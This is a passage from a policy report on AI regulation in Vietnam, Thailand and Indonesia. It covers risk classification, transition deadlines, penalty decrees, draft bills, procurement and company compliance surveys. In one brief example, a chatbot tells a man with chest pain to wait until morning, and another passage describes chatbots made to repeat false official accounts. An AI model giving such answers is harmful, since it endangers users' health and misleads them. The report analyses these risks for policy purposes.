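The AI Law also does not entitle a trader who is refused credit to the reason. Even for a high-risk system, it requires only general public information about how the system works. The ASEAN Guide's sample explanation is more useful to applicants because it tells them how much lower their debt would have to be to be approved, but no bank has to provide it. The law requires fairness and non-discrimination as principles but does not set an acceptable difference in approval rates between men and women.

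Banking rules may fill part of this gap. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, has drafted a circular that would let customers complain about AI-based decisions and require banks to have a person review them, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. It would also ban the use of AI to sell unsuitable products to customers who are vulnerable because of age, disability or financial hardship. The central bank expected the rules to take effect in March, but they were still a draft in April, when Baker McKenzie expected them later in the year (*Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking*, 2026).

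### Chatbots, labels and foreign models

Most Vietnamese who use AI directly will notice the transparency rules first. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or digital signatures, in generated audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public when AI-generated content, including text, could mislead them about real people or events. They must also visibly label imitations of a real person's face or voice. Decree 142 exempts some technical edits, internal use and research.

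Outsiders can easily check compliance with these transparency duties, but compliance does not ensure that a chatbot's answers are correct. A general-purpose chatbot could meet every requirement and still tell a man with chest pain to wait until morning to seek care. It is not on the high-risk list, so no one has to assess its medical answers before launch. If the man died, the incident rules would apply regardless of the chatbot's risk level, but the provider could report the death only if it learned of it and connected it to the chatbot.

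The law has limited reach over the large models behind AI products. Providers must classify AI systems, but not AI models unless the models form part of a system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. If a firm in Hanoi builds a customer-service chatbot on a Californian model, it must classify the chatbot. Decree 142 requires the firm to disclose only information within its lawful access and control. This is fair to a small firm that cannot inspect the model, but its file may contain little about the model, which affects the chatbot's answers most.

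### Deadlines and the request for a moratorium

The AI Law gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Decision 33 has its own transition rules for listed systems.

| System | Start of operation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, education or finance | Before 1 March 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| Other sectors | Before 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
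| Listed as high-risk: healthcare, education or finance | Before 15 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| Listed as high-risk: other sectors | Before 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Listed as high-risk: any sector | Within six months after 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |

A bank that launched automatic lending in July 2026 has until September 2027, while a competitor that launched in October 2026 has until March 2027. Existing systems may keep running until their deadlines unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage. Unlisted systems launched since 1 March 2026 have no transition period.

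Industry asked for an 18-month moratorium. The government has not granted a general pause, but existing systems in healthcare, education and finance get a transition period of 18 months from the date the law took effect, which is nearly the same thing for that part of the market. These sectors have the longest wait, and they include hospitals and lenders, whose mistakes can be among the most harmful. They may also need the most time, since replacing hospital software in a hurry is risky too.

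Providers of new medium-risk systems had to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through the AI portal from 1 March, but the ministry didn't open the portal until 28 August, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) from Báo Chính phủ, the government's news service. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that officials had not announced a formal alternative. For almost six months, a provider could classify its chatbot but had no official way to file the result.

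### What the authorities can enforce now

The Ministry of Science and Technology leads AI supervision, while other ministries cover their own fields and provincial governments supervise locally. Inspectors should examine high-risk systems periodically and whenever there are signs of a violation. They rely on reports, sample tests or independent assessments for medium-risk systems, and look at low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint.

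During an inspection, a company must provide technical files, logs and training data. Whether it can withhold source code is less clear. The law exempts source code from the explanations that providers must give the authorities, but another article requires officials to keep any source code they receive confidential.

Authorities can already order a system suspended, recalled or reassessed after a serious incident. People who suffer damage can sue for compensation, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in severe cases. Enforcement is weakest for violations that would normally draw an administrative fine, such as a missing dossier or a late incident report. The AI Law makes violations punishable but leaves the details to a government decree, and the government does not appear to have issued one.

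An earlier, much tougher draft of the law set a maximum fine of VND 2 billion (about US$76,000) for organisations and allowed fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations, VietNamNet reported. The final text specifies no fine amounts.

Since August 2026 the government has issued three penalty decrees in neighbouring fields:

- **Decree 330** covers cybersecurity and personal data, according to LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026). It could apply to a bank that leaks customers' records through a chatbot.
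- **Decree 401** covers the digital technology industry and caps fines for organisations at VND 200 million (about US$7,600), according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It takes effect on 22 December, as Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports.
- **Decree 415** covers science and technology, including breaches of the rules for regulatory sandboxes, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). Because the AI Law runs its sandbox under the same body of law, this decree may apply to companies that break the terms of an AI trial.

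Decree 401 is probably not the missing penalty decree, because it enforces rules on the digital technology industry, and the AI Law repealed the AI chapter of the statute that governs that industry. The offences in the government's summary include failing to supply data to an industry database and obstructing lawful software development. Even if the decree did apply, its maximum fine of VND 200 million would do little to deter a large lender. Under the draft law, a bank with annual revenue of VND 10 trillion could have been fined 2% of that revenue, or VND 200 billion.

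No authority appears to have fined a provider or suspended a system under the AI Law yet. Minor cases may have gone unreported, although the law requires officials to publish their inspection conclusions and penalty decisions. The lack of cases is unsurprising because most existing systems are still in their transition periods. A continued lack of cases would be more significant in late 2027, after the last of the current deadlines.

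A legal record of this kind sets out duties but doesn't show whether people fulfil them. For example, a hospital must be able to override its surgical robot, but a researcher would have to watch an operation or read the logs to find out whether the staff can do it in time. The portal could provide evidence about the second of the four steps from rule to safety, because the number of notifications would indicate how many providers have at least classified their systems.

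### Vague criteria, scarce testers and control of content

Critics can fairly call the law's definition of high risk vague. It sets no threshold for "significant damage", so two providers could interpret the term as differently as the two bank employees interpreted the ASEAN Guide. Decision 33 removed much of this uncertainty by listing particular systems, but it excludes all others. Some entries also still need interpretation, since a bank has to know what counts as a "high-value" transaction and a publisher of learning software has to know when a data source is "uncontrolled".

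Self-classification makes the remaining vagueness more serious. Providers save money by choosing a lower risk level, and those that choose low risk do not have to notify anyone. Officials can question a medium-risk declaration on the portal, but a system wrongly classified as low-risk will not appear there. The ministry would have to find it through complaints or by comparing the portal with products on the market.

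Testing capacity is harder to judge. Outside certification requires recognised bodies with suitable methods, and guidance on those methods was still pending in June 2026. The listed systems range from flight control to surgery, and an engineer who can assess software for railway signals cannot necessarily assess a surgical robot. If too few bodies are ready by March 2027, the government will have to stop some systems, accept weaker assessments or postpone the deadline.

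The law does offer start-ups and small firms financial support for assessments and free self-assessment tools. Authorities may accept results from a regulatory sandbox, and the law encourages agreements with other countries to recognise each other's assessments. Under such an agreement, Vietnam could accept a competent foreign test of the German robot instead of repeating it. But a foreign assessment would be less useful for a Vietnamese-language teaching system, which needs testers who know the language and the curriculum.

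The objection about state control applies to the law's purpose as well as its administration. The AI Law bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. A ban on deepfakes can protect a pensioner from a fraudster who calls her using a fake of her son's voice. But Vietnam is a one-party state that restricts political speech, and officials could also use broad terms such as "social order" against a satirical video of a minister.

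Other laws add to this concern. The government has introduced fines of up to VND 50 million (about US$1,900) for social media users who share false information, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news*. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed tougher penalties for creating and spreading false content with AI, as Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported. A new data security law prohibits using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). By contrast, there is apparently no fine yet for a bank that skips the conformity assessment of its lending software.

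Content control can even make deployed models less safe. A provider that makes its chatbot refuse questions about a land dispute may satisfy the authorities without protecting any user from harm. If the chatbot instead repeats a false official account, it has become less safe, because the definition of safety includes avoiding false answers. Anyone counting Vietnamese enforcement cases in future will have to separate those that protected patients, borrowers or fraud victims from those that protected the government from criticism.

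### What the law adds to the ASEAN Guide

Some parts of Vietnam's AI Law, such as its list of high-risk systems and its 72-hour reporting period, could have appeared in a voluntary guide. Other parts depend on legal force, because a guide cannot give an inspector access to a company's logs, order a hospital to switch off a robot, or make a bank compensate a borrower when nobody has broken a rule.

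These powers matter most when safety costs a company money. Suppose a lender saves on loan officers by letting its software decide alone. The lender is not accountable to anyone under the ASEAN Guide, but a trader who can prove a loss has a claim against it under the AI Law. The trader would still need evidence that the software caused the loss, which is difficult to get for someone who has received only a refusal.

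The AI Law also covers public agencies, which the data protection acts of Singapore and Malaysia exempt. The law firms' examples from the seven entries on ethnic and religious affairs all concern government work, such as ranking applications for benefits or stopping payments on suspicion of fraud. An agency that uses a high-risk system must write and publish an impact assessment, except for any state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. A family that loses a benefit because of a faulty score could use the assessment to challenge the decision, unless the agency has classified the relevant part as secret.

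## Thailand and Indonesia: guidance in use, binding rules in draft

Thailand and Indonesia both began with voluntary AI guidance and have since decided to add binding rules, but neither had finished by early December 2026. Thailand has a detailed bill that its Cabinet does not appear to have approved. Indonesia has two draft presidential regulations that the president apparently has not signed. For now, companies in both countries are bound mainly by older rules on data protection, electronic systems and banking.

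### Thailand's guidance for companies

Thailand's Cabinet approved a set of AI ethics principles in 2021. The next year the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, opened an AI governance centre to turn such principles into practical advice. The centre's best-known product is a guideline for executives, which ETDA outlines in *Thailand’s AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023). A company that follows it sets up a governance council of senior managers and legal, business and technical staff. The council decides where AI is worth using and how much risk to accept. It also oversees each system from design to retirement. The company tells users when they are dealing with AI and gives them a way to report errors.

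The guideline has the same three levels of human involvement as the ASEAN Guide, and its examples show that a company can apply them loosely. It gives software that helps doctors diagnose disease as an example of a human in the loop, and chatbots and product recommendations as examples of a human out of the loop, where nobody can intervene. Leaving humans out of the loop is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, but a clinic could cite the same example for a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, because the example is based on the type of software rather than on what people ask it.

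The ministry and ETDA issued a second guideline, on generative AI, on 30 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*. For organisations that want to use generative AI, it explains the technology's limits and risks. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reports that ETDA planned up to 50 guidelines, tools and checklists, including one on buying AI systems.

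The centre also runs courses and other events, which reached more than 20,000 participants in 2024, according to its entry in an OECD policy database, *AI Governance Center* (2025). The entry also mentions a sandbox for testing large language models. *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the centre released 12 toolkits for assessing ethical impact and held Thailand's first AI red-teaming exercise, which focused on banking. The exercise is the most relevant of these activities to the safety of deployed models because it examined how systems behave under attack. However, Tanaset gives no results and does not mention any bank that changed a system afterwards.

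### Why officials decided guidance was not enough

The Thai government has been unusually frank about the limits of its 2021 ethics principles. *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), its entry in the OECD database, reports that their "widespread implementation remains limited". In terms of the four steps from rule to safety, the government had adopted a rule, but few organisations had changed their practice. The entry gives no figures. ETDA first responded by writing a more practical guideline, which is also voluntary.

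By June 2025 ETDA wanted a law. Its senior adviser, Sak Segkhoonthod, told Leesa-nguansuk that enforcement so far had relied on soft law and that Thailand needed a statute to deal with AI's effects. The ministry's top civil servant, Wisit Wisitsora-at, wanted the same rules for all developers and providers, according to The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025). A common complaint about voluntary rules is that a careful company pays for tests that its competitor can skip.

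Thai officials wanted an AI law partly for reasons unrelated to safety. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, they wanted it to remove legal obstacles, such as transport rules that had no place for autonomous vehicles. Their support for legislation is therefore weaker evidence against voluntary guidance than it may seem.

### From the 2022 decree to the 2026 bill

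Thailand's first draft, a royal decree that went out for comment in October 2022, followed the EU closely. It banned social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places, and required a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023). It exempted systems supervised by regulators such as the Bank of Thailand if those regulators' rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict. A separate draft law aimed to promote AI innovation.

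Work then stalled for about two years. ETDA resumed it in May 2025, explaining that the EU-style drafts needed to fit Thai conditions better, according to AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). It published principles instead of a full text. Regulators in each industry, rather than the statute, would list prohibited and high-risk systems. Ignoring a risk management standard would not in itself be an offence, but could make a provider liable if someone was harmed. ETDA was also considering a right to an explanation and a right to contest AI decisions, possibly for high-risk systems only.

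About 80 organisations commented, including Google and Microsoft. The Thaiger describes their response as supportive but notes doubts about whether industry regulators were ready to supervise AI. An executive at the software company Amity wanted a portal for reporting incidents and objective criteria for high risk, such as the number of users and the potential damage. MLex's *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* reports that other critics objected that the principles were too broad and contained no safeguards for medium-risk uses.

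ETDA meant to send the draft to the Cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, it published a new bill for consultation in July 2026. One law firm, Tilleke & Gibbins, dates the release to 2 July, and another, Baker McKenzie (2026), dates it to 9 July. The news service MLex described the bill on 7 July, so ETDA probably released the text first and opened the formal consultation a week later.

### How the Thai bill would work

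The bill covers AI activities that affect people in Thailand, even if they take place abroad. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives the fullest account of its mechanism, which sorts systems as follows:

- **Prohibited:** systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, systems that cause unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data, and others that a national AI committee may add.
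- **High risk:** systems that a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities.
- **Designated:** systems that a further decree may subject to notification, registration or licensing before anyone deploys them.

The high-risk fields do not include finance, employment or education. Software that scores small loans would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, even if it wrongly refused many applicants, unless officials found another basis for covering it. The ban on broad-scale discrimination might apply if the software relied on irrelevant data, but a bank would argue that its data predict repayment. In health, by contrast, a decree could cover diagnostic software, which Vietnam's list omits.

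**Duties.** A provider of a high-risk system would have to make it fit for purpose, fair, transparent and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator could publish guidelines in 13 areas, including bias, cybersecurity and complaint handling. A deployer would have to manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee the system and report unforeseen risks. It would also have to keep operating logs for at least six months, which may be too short in medicine. If software missed a tumour and the patient learned of it a year later, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the logs that might explain the mistake.

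Under Thailand's draft rules, liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove intent or negligence. The only defences would be force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order. Liability would also be joint, so a patient could probably claim from the hospital or its supplier, whichever was easier to reach. A foreign provider serving Thai deployers or users would need a local coordinator or representative, which should make the provider easier to sue.

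**Suspension and blocking.** The regulator could first order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures. With the minister's approval, it could then ask a court to suspend the service temporarily or order a recall. If a provider still refused to comply, the court could order internet companies to block the system in Thailand. Tanaset says ETDA could suspend and block services itself, but Tilleke & Gibbins' account of the court's role is more specific. The 2025 principles relied on administrative orders. Requiring a court order slows the process but offers some protection against a ministry that wants to block a chatbot because it dislikes the chatbot's answers.

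The fines range from 1 million to 5 million baht, or about US$30,000 to US$150,000. In the earlier loan example, proper human review took nearly twenty full-time employees. If twenty Thai loan officers earned 25,000 baht a month each, they would cost 6 million baht a year, so a lender could save more by not employing them than it would lose to the largest fine. Even if a decree covered lending, the threat of compensation claims or suspension would probably do more than a fine to change the lender's conduct.

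The bill would also require developers of software that makes synthetic images, audio or video to embed machine-readable marks. People who publish such content about subjects like elections, investments or medicines would have to disclose its origin. Tanaset mentions ethical impact assessments for government systems and a public registry that would let citizens find out which agencies use AI. The right to an explanation does not appear in Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of the 2026 text.

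Thailand's draft AI bill leaves many of the main duties to future decrees and guidance, according to Tun-atiruj (2026) in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026), the bill does not explain what counts as an adequate preventive measure or clearly name a single regulator. The provisions on risk control and serious incidents would take effect 180 days after publication, but a hospital would not know whether its software was high-risk until the relevant decree appeared.

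### Status since the consultation

The consultation closed on 14 August 2026. ETDA then had to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text before the ministry could ask the Cabinet for approval in principle, after which the draft would go to Parliament. On 19 August, Tanaset listed Cabinet review as a task for the rest of the year, and the Cabinet appears not to have given its approval by early December. In July, Rajah & Tann Asia reported a general expectation that the law would take between six months and two years to pass and come into force. It would therefore take effect between early 2027 and mid-2028, and Thailand's record so far makes the later date more likely.

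While Thailand's AI bill is in draft, its privacy regulator treats the existing Personal Data Protection Act as an enforceable framework for any AI system that processes personal data. The regulator's chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, said in *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) that it was preparing guidance on AI under the act. Mondaq's *Thailand drafts AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers* summarises separate draft guidelines for financial firms. These use the same four principles as Singapore's central bank and make boards and executives responsible for oversight. As in Singapore, the guidelines would gain force from the supervisor's other powers over the firms.

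### TH-AI Passport: safety through procurement

A government can also influence AI systems as a customer. The Thai state became a very large customer in August 2026, when it launched TH-AI Passport, a scheme that offers citizens access to more than 30 commercial models. The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026) reports that the scheme costs 1,621 million baht and attracted controversy before anyone had logged in. That is about 324 baht (US$10) per person if it reaches its target of five million people. Microsoft's estimate for Thailand implies roughly six million AI users in early 2026, so the scheme could increase that number considerably.

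The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society runs the scheme, and ETDA, the agency that drafted the AI bill, belongs to the same ministry. The ministry could therefore have made some of the bill's aims a condition of sale without waiting for Parliament. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, suggests contract terms for institutions that buy AI:

- advance notice when a supplier changes a model
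- incident reports within a fixed time
- cooperation with regulators' inspections
- a right to suspend use

Test results in Thai would be an obvious addition to a scheme like TH-AI Passport. The ministry could ask each developer for its models' failure rates on a common set of Thai questions about medicines, debt and self-harm, and drop the worst models. ETDA's centre already tests language models in its sandbox, so it has at least some of the expertise needed.

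There is no public sign that the ministry did this. Xinhua's report on the launch describes the models, the registrations and a system for learning AI skills, but mentions no safety conditions. The contracts may contain unpublicised conditions, but users cannot check or rely on those. More than 1.3 million people had registered before the platform opened on 31 August.

Procurement also has limits, because a developer with customers worldwide may refuse special terms for Thailand, and the scheme would be less attractive without the most popular models. But the ministry was choosing among more than 14 developers, which gave it more bargaining power than any Thai hospital or bank has alone. The AI bill would make such terms routine for some purchases, because the national committee could prescribe contract clauses on risk, security and termination for AI services to government and critical infrastructure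 agencies. It is less clear whether those clauses would cover a service that the government buys for citizens.

### Indonesia's circular and banking guidance

Indonesia's main text on AI ethics is a circular that its communications minister signed in December 2023. It addresses companies that develop AI software and public and private operators of electronic systems, a category that includes most online services. It lists nine values, including inclusivity, security, transparency and the protection of personal data, and asks organisations to write internal policies on AI ethics. It also advises against letting AI make decisions on matters "concerning humanity", a phrase so vague that it is unclear whether it covers, for example, a hospital's triage software.

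A ministerial circular has no place in Indonesia's formal hierarchy of legislation and cannot create new duties for companies or penalties for ignoring it. The circular does refer to existing laws, and an official investigating a breach of one of them might ask whether the company had followed the circular. On its own, it binds companies about as little as the ASEAN Guide does, and it is much less detailed, with no risk rating or assessment form.

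Indonesia's AI governance guidance for banks has stronger backing because it comes from Otoritas Jasa Keuangan (OJK), the financial regulator that licenses and inspects them. The guidance, published in April 2025, covers AI systems from development to monitoring and expects people to remain responsible for the results. OJK's supervisory role means its advice can gain force, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore's does, but how much it has gained is unknown. A published review like Singapore's of 2024 would show whether Indonesian banks act on the guidance.

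Kashyap uses the OJK guidance to argue that Indonesian institutions can test their AI systems without waiting for new rules. A bank can check a foreign model on Indonesian loan files now, and narrow its use of the model if the supplier won't provide documentation. Kashyap is right that the law allows this. The guidance's weakness is that it doesn't require either step, so a bank can skip them to save money.

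### The Indonesian laws that already bind

The Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 requires operators to run their systems reliably and securely. It also makes the operator of an "electronic agent", or software that acts automatically, responsible for the legal consequences of its transactions. If an automated shopping assistant orders ten refrigerators instead of one, the company that runs it is responsible unless the customer was careless.

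Under regulations from 2019 and 2020, digital services must register with Indonesia's communications ministry, which can order them to remove prohibited content and block those that refuse. The ministry used these powers to block the chatbot Grok in January 2026. The powers work against content that an official can recognise as illegal, but they are much less useful against scoring software whose mistakes appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

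Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 deals more directly with such software. People may object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on them. Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk processing, which includes decisions of this kind. The law covers public bodies as well as companies, unlike its counterparts in Singapore and Malaysia.

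The ASEAN Guide let the bank in the earlier loan example decide that refused traders needed no human review. Under the data protection law, a refused trader could object, although the bank might reply that refusing a small loan has no significant effect. The law leaves the procedure for objections to a further regulation. When the law's two-year transition ended in October 2024, the government had issued neither that regulation nor a decree setting up the data protection agency, so there was no agency to enforce the trader's right.

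### The two presidential regulations

The Indonesian government has been preparing one presidential regulation on a national AI roadmap and another on AI ethics. Reports on their progress have hardly changed over six months:

- **23 June 2026:** Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026) described a presidential regulation on AI as in preparation and presented it largely as a way to raise productivity.
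- **17 July:** The government was preparing both the roadmap and the ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026).
- **September:** Both regulations awaited President Prabowo Subianto's signature, as Kashyap notes.
- **20 October:** Wicaksono (2026), in *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*, again described them as in preparation.
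- **17 November:** Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission responsible for digital affairs, argued that Indonesia still had no AI regulation, as reported by Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*.

Laksono was asking for a statute, so his remark does not quite prove that the regulations were unsigned. But if they had been signed in the preceding weeks, he would probably have mentioned it, and there is no evidence that they have been signed since.

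The roadmap would bind ministries far more than companies. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing for parliament, Budiman (2026) explains that the roadmap is meant to ensure that existing laws on electronic transactions, data protection and copyright are applied consistently, not to replace them. A related white paper is mostly about what the state should build and fund. A Jakarta Post report republished by APSN (2025) lists a proposal for a sovereign AI fund and eight "quick win" projects, including software to monitor the free school meals programme and forecast crop yields.

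The ethics regulation could reach further because a presidential regulation, unlike a circular, is binding law. However, it ranks below a statute and cannot create criminal offences. It will probably direct ministries to write AI rules for their own fields, so it would affect a hospital or lender only after the health ministry or OJK had acted. Even a regulation that bound only the government would matter for safety, since ministries deploy AI themselves. For example, children could fall ill if software that monitors school meals missed a kitchen with poor hygiene.

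A statute is further away. Laksono's commission wants an AI bill on parliament's list for 2027. The head of the legislative committee, Bob Hasan, replied that the bill would need an academic paper making the case for it, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. The commission is also still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills. One of Laksono's arguments was that Malaysia and Singapore already have detailed AI rules, but neither has an AI statute. The communications ministry has begun work on further rules about cyberattacks by AI agents, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

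### The two paths compared

| | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Main voluntary texts | Ethics principles (2021), guidelines for executives (2023) and on generative AI (2024) | Ethics circular (2023), banking guidance (2025) |
| Binding AI rules in draft | One bill | Two presidential regulations, with a bill under discussion |
| Whom they would bind | Developers, providers, deployers and platforms | Probably ministries first |
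| Compensation for victims | Strict, joint liability | No known change to existing law |
| Sanctions | Fines, and suspension or blocking by court order | Probably those in existing laws |
| Stage in early December 2026 | After consultation, before Cabinet approval | Apparently awaiting signature |

Thailand has chosen to draft a bill, which is slower to adopt than Indonesia's regulations but has broader reach. The bill could give a patient a claim against a hospital's supplier, which no Indonesian draft is known to do. Indonesia's regulations need only a signature but are also late, so a slow parliament cannot fully explain the region's delays.

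### Did guidance prepare companies or postpone the law?

Supporters of voluntary rules often describe them as practice for binding ones, and Thailand offers some support for this view. The executives' guideline and the bill both call for risk management, competent human oversight and a way to complain. A company that set up a governance council in 2023 should need less time to comply than one that starts when the law passes. ETDA may also write more workable decrees because of what it has learned from running a sandbox and training courses.

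The opposite view is that guidance lets a government appear active while it puts off harder decisions. The dates fit this view too. ETDA published both of its main guidelines during the two-year pause in legislation, and Indonesia's circular was still its main text on AI ethics nearly three years after the minister signed it. But the delays could have other causes. Thailand changed prime minister three times between August 2023 and September 2025, and ETDA had doubts about copying the EU. Indonesia got a new president in October 2024. To show that guidance caused the delay, a researcher would need evidence such as minutes of a meeting where officials postponed a bill because a guideline already existed.

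The claim about preparation is easier to test, because companies' records would show when they began keeping logs or checking for bias. Thailand could collect such evidence through the Thailand AI Readiness Index, which launched in July 2026 and is meant to cover 5,000 organisations in its first year, as Tanaset reports. Assessors could record which organisations had used ETDA's guidelines, then return after the law takes effect to see whether those organisations comply faster than the rest. Companies that chose to follow voluntary guidance were probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect.

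Thailand keeps better records of harm to people, the last of the four steps, for online scams than for AI. Its campaign against scams combines arrests, frozen accounts and blocked phone numbers, and Tanaset reports that by mid-2026 losses reported by victims had fallen by 87.3%. Some of the decline may reflect changes in reporting or scammers moving abroad, but the government counted cases and losses before and after it acted. Neither Thailand nor Indonesia appears to publish a similar count of wrongful loan refusals or dangerous medical answers by AI systems. Without a baseline from the years of guidance, it will be hard to tell whether a binding law prevents more harm than guidance did.

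## Surveys and audits: do companies follow voluntary AI rules?

Many companies report having an AI strategy or committee, but far fewer can show the tests, records and human checks that would make a deployed model safer. The evidence is especially thin in Southeast Asia, because no published survey appears to have asked companies whether they know the ASEAN Guide or have changed anything because of it. The available evidence comes from a few surveys by consultancies, a large review of company disclosures, and audits of promises that AI developers made to governments elsewhere.

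### What executives in the region report

In June 2024, more than 650 people took part in a dialogue that promoted the Guide to businesses, with Microsoft as a partner. This was a good chance for ASEAN to ask whether companies follow the Guide, but neither of the two poll questions published in ASEAN (2024) was about governance. Of the participants who answered, 85% had used AI in their organisation, and 47% were more concerned than excited about generative AI. People who attend such an event probably use AI more than most.

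Deloitte (2024) ran the widest survey of governance, questioning nearly 900 senior leaders in 13 Asia-Pacific markets, including Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Deloitte graded their answers on its own maturity index. Deloitte's *AI at a crossroads* reports that 9% of organisations across the whole sample were "ready", 74% were "in progress" and 17% were "basic". Organisations did better on organisational structure and monitoring than on policies and controls, as FutureCFO reports.

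Accenture's figure is much lower, with fewer than 1% of organisations worldwide having put sufficient responsible AI measures into operation, according to Newsbytes.PH. The gap between 1% and 9% probably reflects where each consultancy set its top grade more than any difference between the companies. Both consultancies also sell advice on AI governance, so they gain if clients believe they have work to do. Executives, by contrast, have an incentive to make their own companies look careful. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

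In July and August 2025, EY (2025) tested executives by asking them to pick the right controls for five AI risks, which is harder to embellish than a self-assessment. On average, 7% of those in Singapore answered correctly, compared with 12% globally. EY, which also sells governance services, decided which answers were right, and a chief executive may reasonably leave such details to specialists. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that years of detailed guidance have made Singapore's business leaders familiar with AI controls. In the same survey, 47% of the Singapore executives found it difficult to create governance frameworks for current AI, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

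Survey results also depend on who answers. SecurityBrief Asia reports that in another survey of Singaporean businesses, 92% of senior leaders said they knew who was responsible for managing AI, but junior employees were less sure. Most governance surveys don't include junior staff, who are often the first to see a chatbot's wrong answers.

In Deloitte's survey, 35% of respondents in Singapore reported a rise in AI incidents over the previous financial year, the highest share among the six Southeast Asian markets, according to TechNode Global. Singapore also has the most guidance, but its companies use more AI and may be better at noticing when it goes wrong, so the figure doesn't show that guidance causes incidents or fails to prevent them.

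### What companies disclose

The best large dataset, from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), relies on company documents rather than executives' answers. Researchers collected annual reports, policies and web pages from 2,972 companies, 1,279 of them in Asia. A language model searched the documents for explicit evidence of each practice, and staff checked at least 10% of the sample. The researchers also invited companies to correct and add to the results.

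| Practice | Share of companies that disclose it |
|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Companies disclose statements of intent most often and routine controls least often. Singapore's central bank found a similar gap between principles and controls in its 2024 review of banks. A register of AI systems is among the most basic controls, because a company cannot test systems it has lost track of.

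Among the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of those operate outside the EU. Only 12% cited the American NIST framework and 10% the international ISO/IEC standards, both of which are voluntary. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as a sign that companies are more likely to follow a legally binding framework. That is plausible, but a company that sells in Europe has to obey the act anyway, so citing it doesn't show that the company freely chose the strictest standard.

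The results don't include a separate figure for the ASEAN Guide. A company that cited it would probably be counted under "other", which covers 43.6% of the companies that named a framework, or about 170 companies worldwide. Even if all of them had meant the ASEAN Guide, which is very unlikely, they would equal only about 13% of the Asian sample.

Asian companies disclose particularly little about protecting their own workers from AI risks such as surveillance and biased decisions. Only 7% of the 1,279 Asian companies studied describe any safeguards, according to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*. Company size may explain part of this, since half of the small companies in the dataset are Asian. Worldwide, 16.4% of the largest companies report independent resources for AI ethics, against 6% of the smallest. This fits Fong's concern about what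 the ASEAN Guide would cost small firms. "Asia" includes much larger economies than ASEAN's, so the figures are only a rough guide to companies in ASEAN countries.

Public disclosures can understate or overstate what companies do. A Thai bank that keeps a careful register but doesn't publish it is counted as having none, and a bank with a good published policy gets full credit even if nobody reads it. Undercounting is probably common where no law requires the information and no investors ask for it. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many companies have a practice. The order of the rows is more informative, unless companies are much more secretive about registers than about strategies.

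### The company examples in the ASEAN guides

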